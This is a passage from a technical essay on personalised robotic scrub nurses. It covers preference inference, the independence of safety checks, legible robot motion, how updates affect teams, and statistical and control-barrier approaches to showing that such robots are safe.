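Comparing demonstrators with one another has a different weakness, which is that it can be inaccurate when they all have similar skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tests a model that estimates each demonstrator's expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. When expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When everyone was between 0.05 and 0.15, they were off by about 0.1 on most tasks, which is as large as the levels themselves. Only 43 to 78 percent of the actions the model labelled as good in that test were actually good, though a second stage of training corrected many of the mistakes.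 Surgical staff are presumably at the upper end of the scale, where the results might differ, but a personal profile has only one demonstrator, so there is nobody to compare them with.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the surgeon was trying to do, but it cannot separate the surgeon's goals from lapses using behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. We can write a person's policy as π = p(R), where the reward R is what the person wants and the planner p is how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. For any other reward R′, some planner p′ produces exactly the same behaviour, so that p′(R′) = π.

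A surgeon who regularly closes before the swab count is complete may value the saved minutes more than the small risk, and be acting sensibly given that preference. Or the surgeon may put the patient first but overestimate how reliably a quick look finds a swab. The recordings would be identical in both cases, but a robot that inferred the first goal would help the surgeon close faster, while one that inferred the second would hold back the suture.

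Armstrong and Mindermann also show that neither recording the person in more situations nor preferring the simplest explanation resolves the ambiguity. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explains that the usual workaround is to assume the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the operating room, a robot that assumed this would treat a surgeon's mistakes as what the surgeon wanted. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward is wrong.

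The robot needs some judgement from outside the data, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is less of an obstacle in surgery than in general, because hospitals have already written down many such judgements. For example, the robot can be told that no surgeon wants to leave a swab in a patient, so it doesn't have to infer this from video.

People can also supply the judgement by labelling bad examples. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns to avoid unsafe behaviour from recordings that somebody has labelled "non-preferred". An earlier method, *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), uses similar recordings to learn to predict which actions are risky. Neither method can detect an unsafe habit that everyone in the department regards as fine.

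Ranking may take less work than the 14,000 comparisons in the electrocautery experiment suggest. Karimi and colleagues found that 815 pairs were enough for the simulated cutting task, and a person who puts 41 recordings in order produces 820 pairs. The recordings would have to start from the same situation, which is easy in simulation but hard with patients. The ranking would also depend on who made it. A surgeon who likes taking blades by hand would put those handovers at the top, and an infection control nurse would put them at the bottom.

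A rule as clear as "blades go in the tray" is simpler to program than to learn. Learned filters are more useful for behaviour that is hard to define, such as crowding the surgeon's elbow.

### The nurse as an independent check

A good scrub nurse sometimes refuses to go along with the surgeon. The nurse may question a request, point out that a glove has touched something unsterile, or insist on finishing a count when the surgeon wants to close.

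Gibbs and Romano describe the nurse's count and the surgeon's examination of the wound as separate defences against leaving something behind. In one of their examples, a heart operation, the team opened a second packet of swabs that held eleven instead of the usual ten. Nobody separated the swabs to check, so the team counted twenty at the end and called the count correct. The surgeon's check depended on the count, because the surgeon examined the wound only when a count was wrong, and so the surgeon didn't look. An X-ray showed the missing swab that evening.

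A robot that adapted its checks to the surgeon would create the same kind of dependence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a swab is in the wound. In nine operations out of ten, the surgeon's examination and the count each have a 2 percent chance of missing it. In the tenth, the surgeon is hurrying and has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the count's chance of missing it stays at 2 percent throughout, both checks miss the swab about once in 1,300 such cases. If the robot learns to hurry with the surgeon, so that the count's chance of missing it also rises to 20 percent in those operations, both miss it about once in 230.

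Real counts can be wrong. Gibbs and Romano report on 46 cases in which a US state penalised hospitals for leaving swabs and similar items inside patients. Staff had called the count correct in 40 of them and had not counted in 5. These figures don't show how often counting works, because they exclude operations in which the count led someone to the missing swab. Staff do act on counts. According to Periop Leader (2026), one health system ordered 1,537 X-rays during operations in just under four years to look for items that might have been left behind.

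Retained items are too rare for a hospital to judge a robot by waiting for them. *Retained Surgical Item Incidence in the United States from 2016 to 2023* found 1.34 cases per 10,000 operations in insurance claims for almost 199 million operations. The rate fell from 1.63 to 1.08 over the period. At the average rate, a surgeon who does 300 operations a year would leave an item in a patient about once in 25 years. A profile that doubled the risk could go unnoticed for most of a career.

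Incident reports are even less useful for this purpose. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received 119 reports of retained objects in 2024, more than in any of the four previous years, according to AORN's *Retained Surgical Items Reports on the Rise* (2025). The claims data imply more than 3,000 cases a year, so most never reach the Commission, and the rise may only mean that hospitals report more. NHS England (2026) provisionally lists 403 "never events", which are serious and preventable incidents, in the year to March 2026. Of these, 121 were retained objects, including 22 surgical instruments or parts of instruments.

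Nurses and trainees do not always speak up when they should. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a review, found that staff hesitated even when they knew of a risk, and that nurses saw raising concerns as risky for themselves and unlikely to help. *To err is human. To speak up?*, by Murphy for the American Medical Association, reports a study that found trainee doctors are much less likely to challenge a senior doctor over a threat to a patient than to challenge a fellow trainee.

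The surgeon's manner strongly affects whether assistants question a mistake. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation in which the surgeon wrongly told them to cut tissue without first sealing it. The surgeon had encouraged some students to give their opinion, and 82 percent of them questioned the instruction and did not cut. The surgeon had told the others to save their questions for next time, and only 30 percent of them questioned the instruction and did not cut. Experienced nurses would probably question such an instruction more often than students in either group, but the difference between the groups is too large to ignore.

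A more recent study, *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues, 2026), tested encouragement in real operations. It followed 371 operations at three Swiss hospitals before and after surgeons began pausing for a 30-to-90-second briefing that ended with an invitation to ask questions. Scrub technicians' ratings of how easily they could have spoken up rose from 5.91 to 6.28 out of 7. The ratings were already high, and they measure how people felt rather than whether anyone spoke.

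These findings suggest that a robot trained to match the surgeon would be much less independent than a nurse. A surgeon who discourages questions leaves few recordings of anyone asking one, so a robot trained to imitate those recordings would learn to stay silent with the surgeons who most need questioning. A reward that penalises delays and corrections would also teach it to stay silent, since a question causes a delay and often gets a sharp reply.

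Engineers could instead build the check as a separate system that doesn't learn from the surgeon. Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, imagine a humanoid scrub nurse that watches for contamination and confirms its actions aloud, though they say that meaningful studies of humanoids' safety are still lacking. Such a system would have one advantage over a junior nurse, who might risk their career by challenging the surgeon.

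Counting is the easiest part to separate, and hospitals can already buy devices that track swabs by barcode or radio tag. However, in two of the 46 cases a barcode system had counted the swabs, and staff had either misread the device or not believed it. Gibbs and Romano also cite a study of US veterans' hospitals in which buying counting technology did not by itself reduce retained items. Even a correct warning from a person may not be enough. AMC PSO's *Guidance to Reduce the Risk of Retained Surgical Items* describes an operation in which staff told the surgeon that a swab was missing and the surgeon went on closing the wound.

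Questioning a request is harder to automate, because it requires knowing what would be reasonable. A profile of the surgeon's habits could help. If a surgeon who always places three clips asks for scissors after two, a nurse who knows the surgeon will wonder whether something is wrong. A robot with a profile could flag the same departure, whereas a generic model might not flag two clips as unusual. But the profile can only reveal departures from the surgeon's habits. Showing that a habit is itself a problem would require a comparison with colleagues or with written rules.

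### Should surgeons be standardised instead?

Some of these hazards would shrink if all surgeons worked the same way, and some people in surgery think they should. They argue that variation itself causes errors, because staff have to remember which surgeon does what. Gibbs and Romano list the lack of a standard counting method among the weaknesses that can lead to retained items. In Recife, compliance improved after the hospital wrote a standard procedure and trained its staff, but the audit covered 30 operations before the change and 17 after, and didn't measure harm to patients. Standard routines also suit robots. Wagner and colleagues attribute the Munich system's high scores for the left trocar partly to the standard procedure for instrument changes there.

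The best evidence on cost is about supplies, such as the preference cards that listed about four times as many items as the teams used. Nobody seems to have worked out the cost of surgeons wanting scissors at different times or a different way up.

People on the other side argue that forcing one style on surgeons adds workload and causes mistakes. No study appears to have tested this directly by having surgeons operate once in their own way and once in an imposed way. Surgeons were frustrated with the eye-tracking robot, which made them request instruments in an unfamiliar way, but this is weak evidence because the robot was also slow. The exception to hands-free passing is a better argument, because it shows that even a safety rule sometimes has to give way to what the surgeon is doing.

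Supporters of personalisation can also cite the review by Lee and colleagues, but it supports standardisation about equally well. About two thirds of the reviewed studies linked efficiency in robot-assisted surgery to team familiarity and awareness of the surroundings, and several counted a new team member as an interruption. If newcomers disrupt the work because they don't know the surgeon's habits, the hospital could reduce the differences between surgeons' habits. Some of the reviewed work recommends a standard way of communicating for much the same reason.

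The case for standardising is strongest for counts, sterility and sharps, where a surgeon's taste has little to do with what is safe for everyone else. It makes more sense to personalise things like the speed of the arm, which people can feel and which need not affect the patient as long as it stays within fixed limits. The hard cases are habits such as using an unusual number of clips or changing the order of steps. A human nurse who finds these strange may ask about them, but a robot that has learned to expect them makes that question less likely. Learning such a habit would probably save a few minutes per operation at most, so the surgeon should first have to show that the habit is at least as safe as the usual practice.

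## How can the team predict a robot whose behaviour changes?

Even a robot that has learned only harmless habits can cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it will do next. Predictability can mean three different things here:

- *Expectation.* The robot does what the surgeon it is helping expects.
- *Legibility.* Someone who doesn't know the robot's next action can quickly work it out by watching.
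- *Consistency.* In the same situation, the robot does today what it did yesterday.

Personalisation can make a robot better match the surgeon's expectations but less legible and consistent. Suppose a surgeon, unlike most colleagues, likes to rinse the area before placing clips, and the robot has learned to fetch the irrigator at that point. The surgeon gets it when expected. A relief nurse who has just taken over knows surgeons usually want the irrigator because of bleeding or smoke, and may start looking for a bleed that isn't there. The surgeon's regular nurse, back from a month's leave, remembers the robot fetching the clip applier at this point and is puzzled too. Kernbach and colleagues cite evidence that people and AI together can do worse than either alone when their expectations don't match.

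### Reading the arm

The best experiments on legibility, which means moving so that people can tell what the robot's goal is, come from outside surgery. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that legible motion may require a different path from the one people expect. When a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, people expect it to go straight there, but at first the straight path looks much the same for either cup. A path that swings out to one side is less efficient but reveals the goal sooner.

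Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a model of how an observer guesses the goal. After the arm has moved from its start S to its current position Q, the observer gives each possible goal G a probability of

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

C is the effort the robot has used so far, and V_G is the least effort it needs to reach G from a given point. A goal therefore becomes less likely the more of a detour the path so far would be on the way there. The legible planner chooses the path that keeps the probability of the true goal highest, giving extra weight to the early part of the movement.

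P(G) is what the observer believed before the arm moved, and it differs between a regular nurse and a relief nurse. Suppose the arm could be going for the scissors or the clip applier, and its movement so far fits the scissors twice as well as the clip applier. A regular nurse who already thought the scissors 90 percent likely becomes 95 percent sure of them, while a relief nurse who started from even odds becomes 67 percent sure. If the movement fits the clip applier twice as well instead, the relief nurse becomes 67 percent sure of the clip applier, but the regular nurse still gives it only an 18 percent chance. Knowing a robot's habits should help people read its usual behaviour faster, but it should also delay them in noticing when the robot does something else.

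Dragan and colleagues tested the legible motion on 18 people, who prepared tea orders with a robot in a laboratory. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. The main measure was the time from the arm's first movement until the participant named the cup or reached for the right ingredients. This time was 33 percent shorter with the legible motion than with the direct one, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups stood far apart, the legible motion made no difference. A third type of motion, from a planner that only avoids collisions, was much worse than both, although the researchers had deliberately chosen its most misleading paths.

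Despite the gain in understanding, total task time did not differ significantly between the legible and direct motions, partly because some participants who had guessed the cup early looked back at the robot to check. The researchers also gave every movement the same duration, so the experiment leaves out any time a real robot would lose by taking the wider path.

One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order each round and was very quick even when the arm's motion was misleading. A nurse who knows a surgeon's profile well would have the same advantage and would hardly need to watch the arm's motion to predict its next move, but a relief nurse would.

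Staff questionnaires may be a poor way to measure legibility and predictability, because people who say a robot is predictable may mostly mean that it is easy to work with. Participants also rated the legible motion as slightly more predictable, and their ratings of the two qualities were closely correlated (0.91). But when 16 other people watched videos without having to guess the cup, about 70 percent chose the direct motion as the one they expected.

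Legible motion would help the nurse and the assistant more than a laparoscopic surgeon, who is looking at a screen. It also takes up space, which is scarce above an instrument table. Exaggerating the robot's path helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that people became less confident about the robot's goal once the path strayed too far from the efficient one.

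### People adapt to the robot as well

Staff can learn how a robot moves, so perhaps its movements don't have to be easy to predict from the start. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), again outside surgery. They showed 25 people online how a robot reached for a bottle at 13 places on a table. Before this training, participants picked the robot's real movement from three candidates 62 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Afterwards they managed 77 percent, so they still chose wrongly in nearly one case out of four.

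The researchers then tried a less natural motion, in which the robot used its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Some of these movements never became highly predictable, even after participants had seen more than twice as many examples. A hospital therefore can't count on staff getting used to whatever movements a robot has learned. A more promising approach is to start with movements that staff can predict with little practice. Robohub's *Robot co-workers in the operating room* (2016) describes a robot arm at the Politecnico di Milano that learned from recordings of human reaching, to make handovers look natural. The article gives no results.

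Familiarity with a robot can also put people at risk. In a further experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa found that training made people more comfortable beside the robot, and many then moved closer to it than was safe. If a robot's behaviour changes after staff have grown confident working close to it, they could be in the way of a new movement.

Experiments in which the person and the robot both adapt are rarer. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) noted that little work had evaluated how people respond to adaptive robot assistants, and this still seems true for surgical robots. A review by Colan and colleagues describes a simulated surgical task in which software agents learned to cooperate by practising with each other, without human demonstrations. Teams of one person and one agent then succeeded every time, with fewer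 collisions when the person controlled the grippers and the agent controlled the cautery tool. But the researchers found it hard to model human behaviour accurately in the simulation, and the review doesn't indicate that the agents kept learning from their human partners.

A simple calculation shows why it could matter if both sides adapt at once. Suppose the robot delivers an instrument four seconds late. Next time, the surgeon signals earlier to make up 70 percent of the delay, and the robot starts sooner to make up 80 percent of it. Together they correct 150 percent of the error, so the instrument arrives two seconds early. Both then correct in the other direction, and the next one is a second late. If a and b are the shares that the surgeon and the robot correct, the error after each exchange is

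new error = (1 − a − b) × old error

If the surgeon corrects 70% of the error after each handover (a = 0.7) and the robot corrects 80% (b = 0.8), the error halves each time but keeps changing direction. If only the surgeon adapts, a 4-second delay falls to 1.2 seconds and then to 0.4, without changing direction. The pair therefore settles faster when only one of them adapts. Real surgeons and robots won't follow such a neat rule, but a robot that corrects itself after every handover could easily overcorrect because the surgeon has already adjusted to it.

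### A better robot can make a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied people who make decisions with an AI system's advice. These people do well by learning where the system tends to fail. An update can make the system more accurate overall and still harm the team if it introduces errors in situations where people have learned to trust the system. The paper calls an update compatible to the extent that the new version is also right in the cases the old version got right.

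In an invented example, a robot makes 100 handovers and gets all 60 routine instruments right but only 20 of the 40 scissors. The surgeon learns to check only the scissors, and so catches all 20 errors. After an update, the robot gets 54 of the routine instruments and 34 of the scissors right. Its accuracy has risen from 80 to 88 percent, but six errors now get past the surgeon, where none did before, because they are in the routine instruments. If the robot still gets right the 20 scissors it got right before, its compatibility is 92.5 percent, or 74 of the 80 handovers that were right before the update.

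Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on data from three high-stakes fields, and they propose adding a penalty for new errors during training. The penalty can reduce accuracy somewhat. For a robotic scrub nurse, that loss would be worth accepting in routine handovers where surgeons take the instrument without looking, but not for instruments that everybody checks anyway.

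In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had 27 people use three kinds of software menu. The top four items stayed fixed in one, changed automatically according to use in another, and changed only when the user rearranged them in the third. People were significantly faster with the fixed menu than with the one that changed automatically. Most preferred the menu they could rearrange, which was also faster than the automatic one under some conditions.

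*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) reports that users were more satisfied when the interface adapted more predictably and when its suggestions were more accurate. But accuracy had the stronger effect on how well users performed, which the researchers had not expected. People may put up with some surprises from a tool that is usually right.

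That finding probably doesn't carry over well to surgery. Someone using a menu is already looking at it, so a wrong suggestion delays them by only a fraction of a second. A laparoscopic surgeon reaches for an instrument without looking, and a wrong one may reach the trocar before anybody notices. A closer comparison is between the menu that people could rearrange themselves and a robot whose settings the surgeon and nurses choose.

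### Changing less often and by less

If the robot learns only between operations, its profile at least stays the same during each one. It adapts somewhat more slowly this way, so it may repeat a mistake until the operation ends. It can still use information from earlier in the same operation, as long as it discards that information afterwards.

Updating the robot between operations is still too frequent for some of the team. A surgeon who operates six times a week would face one small update at a time, but a nurse who works with that surgeon once a week would face six at once. Monthly updates, with notice to everyone who works with the robot, would suit the nurse better. The surgeon would then have to work with a known mistake for up to a month, or have somebody correct that setting by hand.

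Engineers could also limit the size of each update. This works well for continuous settings such as speed or the handover point, but less well for choosing instruments, because a tiny change in the robot's estimates can switch its choice from the clip applier to the scissors. Small updates can also add up unnoticed. A robot that starts 0.2 seconds earlier after each operation will start two seconds earlier after ten. Engineers should therefore also limit the total change since the team was last notified of one.

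If the robot learns by adjusting a handful of settings, it can list the changes for the team. If it learns by retraining a network, engineers could run the old and new versions on the same recordings and show where they differ, for example "offers the irrigator before clipping in 8 of 20 recordings, previously 1". The briefing before the operation would be a good time to report the changes and confirm whose profile is active, which might take ten seconds. A screen could show that clinician's name throughout, but people stop noticing displays that rarely change, so the robot should also say the name aloud whenever the profile changes.

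### Announcing the next instrument

A 2025 review by Riener and colleagues found that surgeons communicate with robotic scrub nurses by gesture, voice and gaze, but that the robots give surgeons only limited information in return. An obvious remedy is for the robot to say the name of the next instrument before it moves. Everyone in the room can hear this, including a relief nurse who has never seen the surgeon's profile.

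If the robot names each instrument and waits one second before moving, the time this adds depends on the operation. The Munich system's scores imply about 22 offers in an average gallbladder removal, of which about five would be wrong or too early. The pauses would take about 22 seconds in total. They would save time overall if somebody stopped all five bad offers and each would otherwise have wasted more than 4.4 seconds, which seems likely with a slow arm. In a knee replacement with 108 handovers, the pauses would take nearly two minutes, which is more than the one minute or so that a familiar scrub nurse seems to save there. The robot would have to speak while moving, or speak only before doing something unusual for that stage of the operation.

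Speech also takes attention. *Taxonomy of communications in the operating room*, a study of 68 instrument deliveries in three heart and chest operations, found that expert staff relied on spoken commands and on the assistant's predictions. When the assistant predicts correctly, nobody needs to speak, so a robot that named every instrument would talk more than a good nurse. Operating rooms are also noisy, and people talk over one another.

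Silent signals don't reach everyone equally. *Are gestures worth a thousand words?* found that in robot-assisted surgery, 66 percent of interactions between the surgeon and the physician assistant were nonverbal, compared with 25 percent between the surgeon and the scrub nurse. A light on the robot's arm might be enough for the people standing next to it, but a surgeon at a console would need a spoken word or a symbol on the screen.

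Bachmann and colleagues propose dividing a handover into phases and deciding what feedback people need in each. Among other things, they suggest contactless haptic feedback, which people feel on the skin without touching anything, so it doesn't break sterility. A surgeon would know the instrument was in place without looking up. But only the surgeon would feel the signal, so it wouldn't help the nurse. The proposal is also only a design framework, and surgeons would have to try it before anyone could say whether they notice the signal during an operation.

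### What to do when unsure

A robot could go back to generic behaviour when it can't determine whether the profile fits. This is sensible before an operation, for instance when nobody has confirmed who is operating. It is less attractive during an operation, because the robot's behaviour would suddenly change for a surgeon who is used to the profile and might not know why.

The robot would often do better to stop predicting and wait for a request, which everybody in the room understands. In the eye-tracking experiment, the robot took about four seconds longer than a nurse to deliver a requested instrument. If a robot with a similar delay waited in six of the 24 exchanges in a gallbladder removal, it would add about 24 seconds.

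The robot could also slow down when it is less confident about what the surgeon is doing. Colan and colleagues list one robot, tested on a phantom, that adjusts its speed this way. A slower arm gives people more time to object, but they may not understand why it has slowed down, because it might also do so when someone is standing close to it. None of these fallbacks helps when the robot is confident but wrong.

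### Whose preferences count?

Colan and colleagues discuss almost only the surgeon's preferences, and warn that adapting to them must be balanced against consistent performance across users. But the robot also affects other people. If it holds a profile only for the surgeon, it will settle every conflict in the surgeon's favour, even though nobody decided that it should. It would be fairer to choose whose preferences the robot follows based on whom each kind of behaviour affects.

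| What the robot adjusts | Whose preference should count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order and timing of instruments | The person operating at that moment | They affect the operation directly |
| Grip and angle of a handover | The person receiving the instrument | This may be the assistant |
| Speed and closeness of the arm | The most cautious person within reach | That person bears the risk and discomfort |
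| Camera view | The person operating, unless the assistant needs a wider view | The assistant must see the instruments they hold |
| Sharps, sterility and counts | Nobody's | The hospital's fixed limits apply |

Averaging people's preferences would often satisfy nobody. Suppose the surgeon wants the arm to move at 50 centimetres per second, and the nurse standing beside it is comfortable with 25. At the average speed, the nurse is still uncomfortable and the surgeon still finds the arm slow. If the robot instead keeps to the nurse's speed only for the half metre where it passes the nurse, it loses one second per handover, or 24 seconds in a gallbladder removal. That is a short delay, and the robot can move at the surgeon's speed everywhere else. Some preferences can't be averaged at all, such as whether an instrument arrives tip up or tip down.

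Conflicts about the operation itself are harder. An assistant may want a wide view to keep an instrument away from the bowel while the surgeon wants a close one to see the duct. The robot doesn't have enough information to decide which matters more, so it should keep the current view and let them settle it aloud, as they would with a human camera holder.

When a relief nurse without a profile joins, the robot should keep using the surgeon's profile for whatever goes into the surgeon's hand, but use cautious default settings when moving around the nurse. It should also say whose profile is active and announce any next step that most surgeons wouldn't expect. The outgoing nurse could pass this on, but scrub staff already leave out about a fifth of what they should say at changeovers. The robot could name each instrument aloud for the first few exchanges, then stop when the nurse says it's no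 longer needed. It should not treat the nurse's hesitations in those exchanges as evidence of what the surgeon wants.

If the newcomer is the surgeon, the robot should stop using the old profile at once. It should wait for requests at first, and offer instruments unasked only after the new surgeon has agreed. Teams that swap between consultant and trainee several times in one operation may find this tedious, and could reasonably choose to run the whole operation without a profile.

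## How can a robot that differs for every user be shown to be safe?

A hospital that tests a personalised robot with one surgeon learns little about how it will behave with another, because the part that chooses the instruments differs between them. Each update to a surgeon's profile can also put earlier tests out of date. Testing every profile from scratch would take more operations than most hospitals could spare. A more realistic approach is to control the worst dangers with limits that are the same for every user, show once that those limits hold, and use smaller tests for what the robot has learned from each user.

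### Three thousand clean handovers

Suppose a robot has the same small probability p of a dangerous failure at every handover, such as dropping a scalpel. The probability of n handovers in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A long clean run would be unlikely if p were high, so testers can take as an upper bound the value of p that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

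To show with 95 percent confidence that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 handovers, testers need about 3,000 handovers without a failure, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. A gallbladder removal has about 24 instrument changes, so the test would take about 125 operations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, explains that researchers can apply the rule to subgroups such as one age group, and a hospital could likewise apply it to one surgeon. The number of operations needed grows quickly if the hospital wants more confidence, if a failure occurs, or if the hospital tests many surgeons.

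| What the hospital wants to show | Handovers | Gallbladder removals |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000 for one surgeon, 95% confidence, no failures | 3,000 | 125 |
| The same with 99% confidence | 4,600 | 192 |
| The same with 95% confidence, after one failure | 4,700 | 198 |
| The first row for forty surgeons, each tested separately | 120,000 | 5,000 |

One failure in 1,000 handovers is a lenient target, since it allows about one dangerous failure every 42 operations. Testing this way is impractical for rarer harms. Surgeons leave an item in a patient in about 1.34 of every 10,000 operations, and a hospital would need more than 22,000 operations with no item left behind to show that a robot had not made that rate worse.

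The calculation assumes that testers notice every failure, that the test operations resemble later ones, that the robot doesn't change, and that handovers are independent. The last assumption is doubtful, because all 24 handovers in an operation share one patient, one instrument table and one set of lights. In the extreme case, a robot that failed one handover in an operation would fail all 24. The 125 operations would then provide only 125 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 40.

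Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study this problem for nuclear plants and self-driving cars, where failures can also come in clusters. They find that assuming test results are independent is sometimes harmless. But an assessor who doubts that assumption and starts with too little confidence in the system can become less confident after a long run without failures, roughly because the run may mean only that successes come in clusters too.

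Updates make safety even harder to show. A surgeon who removes three gallbladders a week needs almost ten months to reach 125 operations. If the hospital updates the profile monthly, each version performs about 300 handovers, too few to show a failure rate below about 1 in 100.

### Borrowing evidence from other profiles

Testers could pool results from the forty surgeons and stop after 3,000 handovers in total, or about three operations each. That would bound the average failure rate but not the rate for each surgeon. If 39 profiles never failed and one failed in 4 percent of handovers, the average would be 1 in 1,000, but the surgeon with the failing profile would face about one dangerous failure per operation.

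One compromise is to give old evidence some weight without treating it as new. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) does this for a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. In its example, an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 percent confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000. The method uses the most pessimistic prior belief that fits both statements.

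After 200 summer drives without a failure, the assessor can be 84 percent confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 drives. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter drives raises this to 90 percent. In this example, the winter drives replace only about 120 summer drives. If the same ratio held for handovers, 42 operations with an old profile would replace five with a new one. Each further piece of old evidence adds less.

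This is probably too generous for a robot that learns. The car's software stayed the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites earlier results for vehicles that change, but those results depend on the assumption that the change is an improvement. An assessor has little reason to assume this about a new profile learned from a different surgeon.

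### Limits that hold for every profile

Engineers can avoid much of this testing by adding a separate piece of software, often called a safety filter, that checks each movement the learned policy selects before the robot makes it. The filter changes or blocks any movement that would break a fixed limit. If it works for every movement the policy could possibly select, it works for every profile, including ones that don't exist yet.

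One common filter uses a control barrier function. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then allows only velocities v for which

∇h(x) · v ≥ −α h(x)

Here x is the position of the arm, ∇h is the direction in which h grows fastest, and α sets how cautious the filter is. In the simplest case, h is the distance to a forbidden zone around the surgeon's face. With α at 2 per second, the arm can approach at up to 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres from the zone, at up to 4 centimetres per second when it is 2 centimetres away, and not at all when it reaches the edge. The surgeon's profile doesn't appear in the formula, so one proof covers all forty surgeons.

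In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on a simulated robot that pushes a needle through a wound. The filter kept the needle inside a safe region, an ellipsoid around the stitch meant to stop the robot from pulling the needle out and tearing the tissue. However, the simulator couldn't run the filter live, so the researchers applied it to a recorded movement afterwards.

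The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot measures its position correctly and follows the commanded speed closely. In its basic form it also covers only the robot's own movement, so a surgeon who leans towards the arm can enter the danger zone while the robot stands still. The vision-based monitor on the RoboAssist humanoid took 4.8 seconds to respond to people. Engineers therefore have to test the real filter as well as prove its formula. They can test it on a bench, with commands much worse than any profile is likely to produce. At one command a minute, 3,000 tests take 50 hours, compared with 5,000 operations for the forty surgeons.

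Other limits are simple rules, such as putting blades in the tray or holding back the closing suture until the circulating nurse confirms the count. But the robot has to recognise a blade to follow the blade rule, and keeping blades in a fixed slot would be more reliable than using a camera. The rule also means that a human nurse would have to hand over the blade when the surgeon can't look away.

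Limits can stop a robot from being useful. An arm that stops halfway to the surgeon with a pair of scissors has broken no limit, but someone has to take the scissors from it. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a 2025 study, a filter kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also kept it from lifting the bag. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, explain that a filter can make a robot circle endlessly or come to rest in the wrong place. They reduce these problems by designing the controller and the filter together, an approach they tested in numerical obstacle-avoidance experiments. Designing the two together would be harder with a learned policy that changes with every profile.

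### The wrong instrument, gently delivered

A robot can obey every limit on force, speed and space and still hand over the wrong instrument. It might offer scissors when the duct needs another clip, while moving slowly, stopping in the right place and letting go at the right moment. It also breaks no limit by standing still when the surgeon needs suction for a bleed. Whether either behavior is a mistake depends on what is happening inside the patient.

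Engineers could turn the Munich system's table of instruments and phases into a hard rule, so that the robot never offered a retrieval bag during clipping. This would prevent some absurd offers, but it wouldn't stop the robot from offering scissors when the surgeon needed clips, because both belong to the same part of the operation. A strict table would also block an unusual instrument when the surgeon needed it.

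So safety here depends partly on people catching the robot's mistakes. Suppose the Munich system's five or so bad offers per gallbladder removal are all wrong instruments, and the surgeon and nurse overlook one in 100 of them. A wrong instrument would then reach the patient about once in 20 operations, or once in 480 handovers, which misses the target of 1 in 1,000. As the robot improves, people may check it less carefully. If wrong offers fell to one per operation but the team overlooked one in 20, wrong instruments would reach the patient just as often.

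### Building the assurance case

An assurance case brings these kinds of evidence into one argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a widely applicable method with six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fit it into a standard pattern of argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and reports 34 items of evidence.

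In this method, developers start from the dangers of the whole system and turn them into requirements they can test on the model. For example, "identify pedestrians" becomes a limit on how far the software's box around a person may extend beyond the person's outline. For a robotic scrub nurse, "don't interrupt clipping" might become a limit on the share of recordings in which the robot offers scissors before the last clip. Hawkins and colleagues also note that a backup that doesn't use machine learning can reduce what developers must show about the learned part, which is the main argument for fixed limits.

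The top claim for a handover robot could be: "In gallbladder removals at this hospital, with a scrub nurse supervising, the robot adds no more risk than a human nurse doing the same handovers." The hospital would have to measure how often human nurses make dangerous mistakes, which would take many operations. The claim rests on five others.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
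| The robot stays within fixed limits under any profile | Proofs, bench tests with bad commands, sensor checks | New hardware, sensors or filter |
| What it has learned is suitable | Acceptance tests and shadow-mode results | Every new profile and update |
| It runs the right person's profile | Trials with swaps between consultant and trainee | New way of identifying users |
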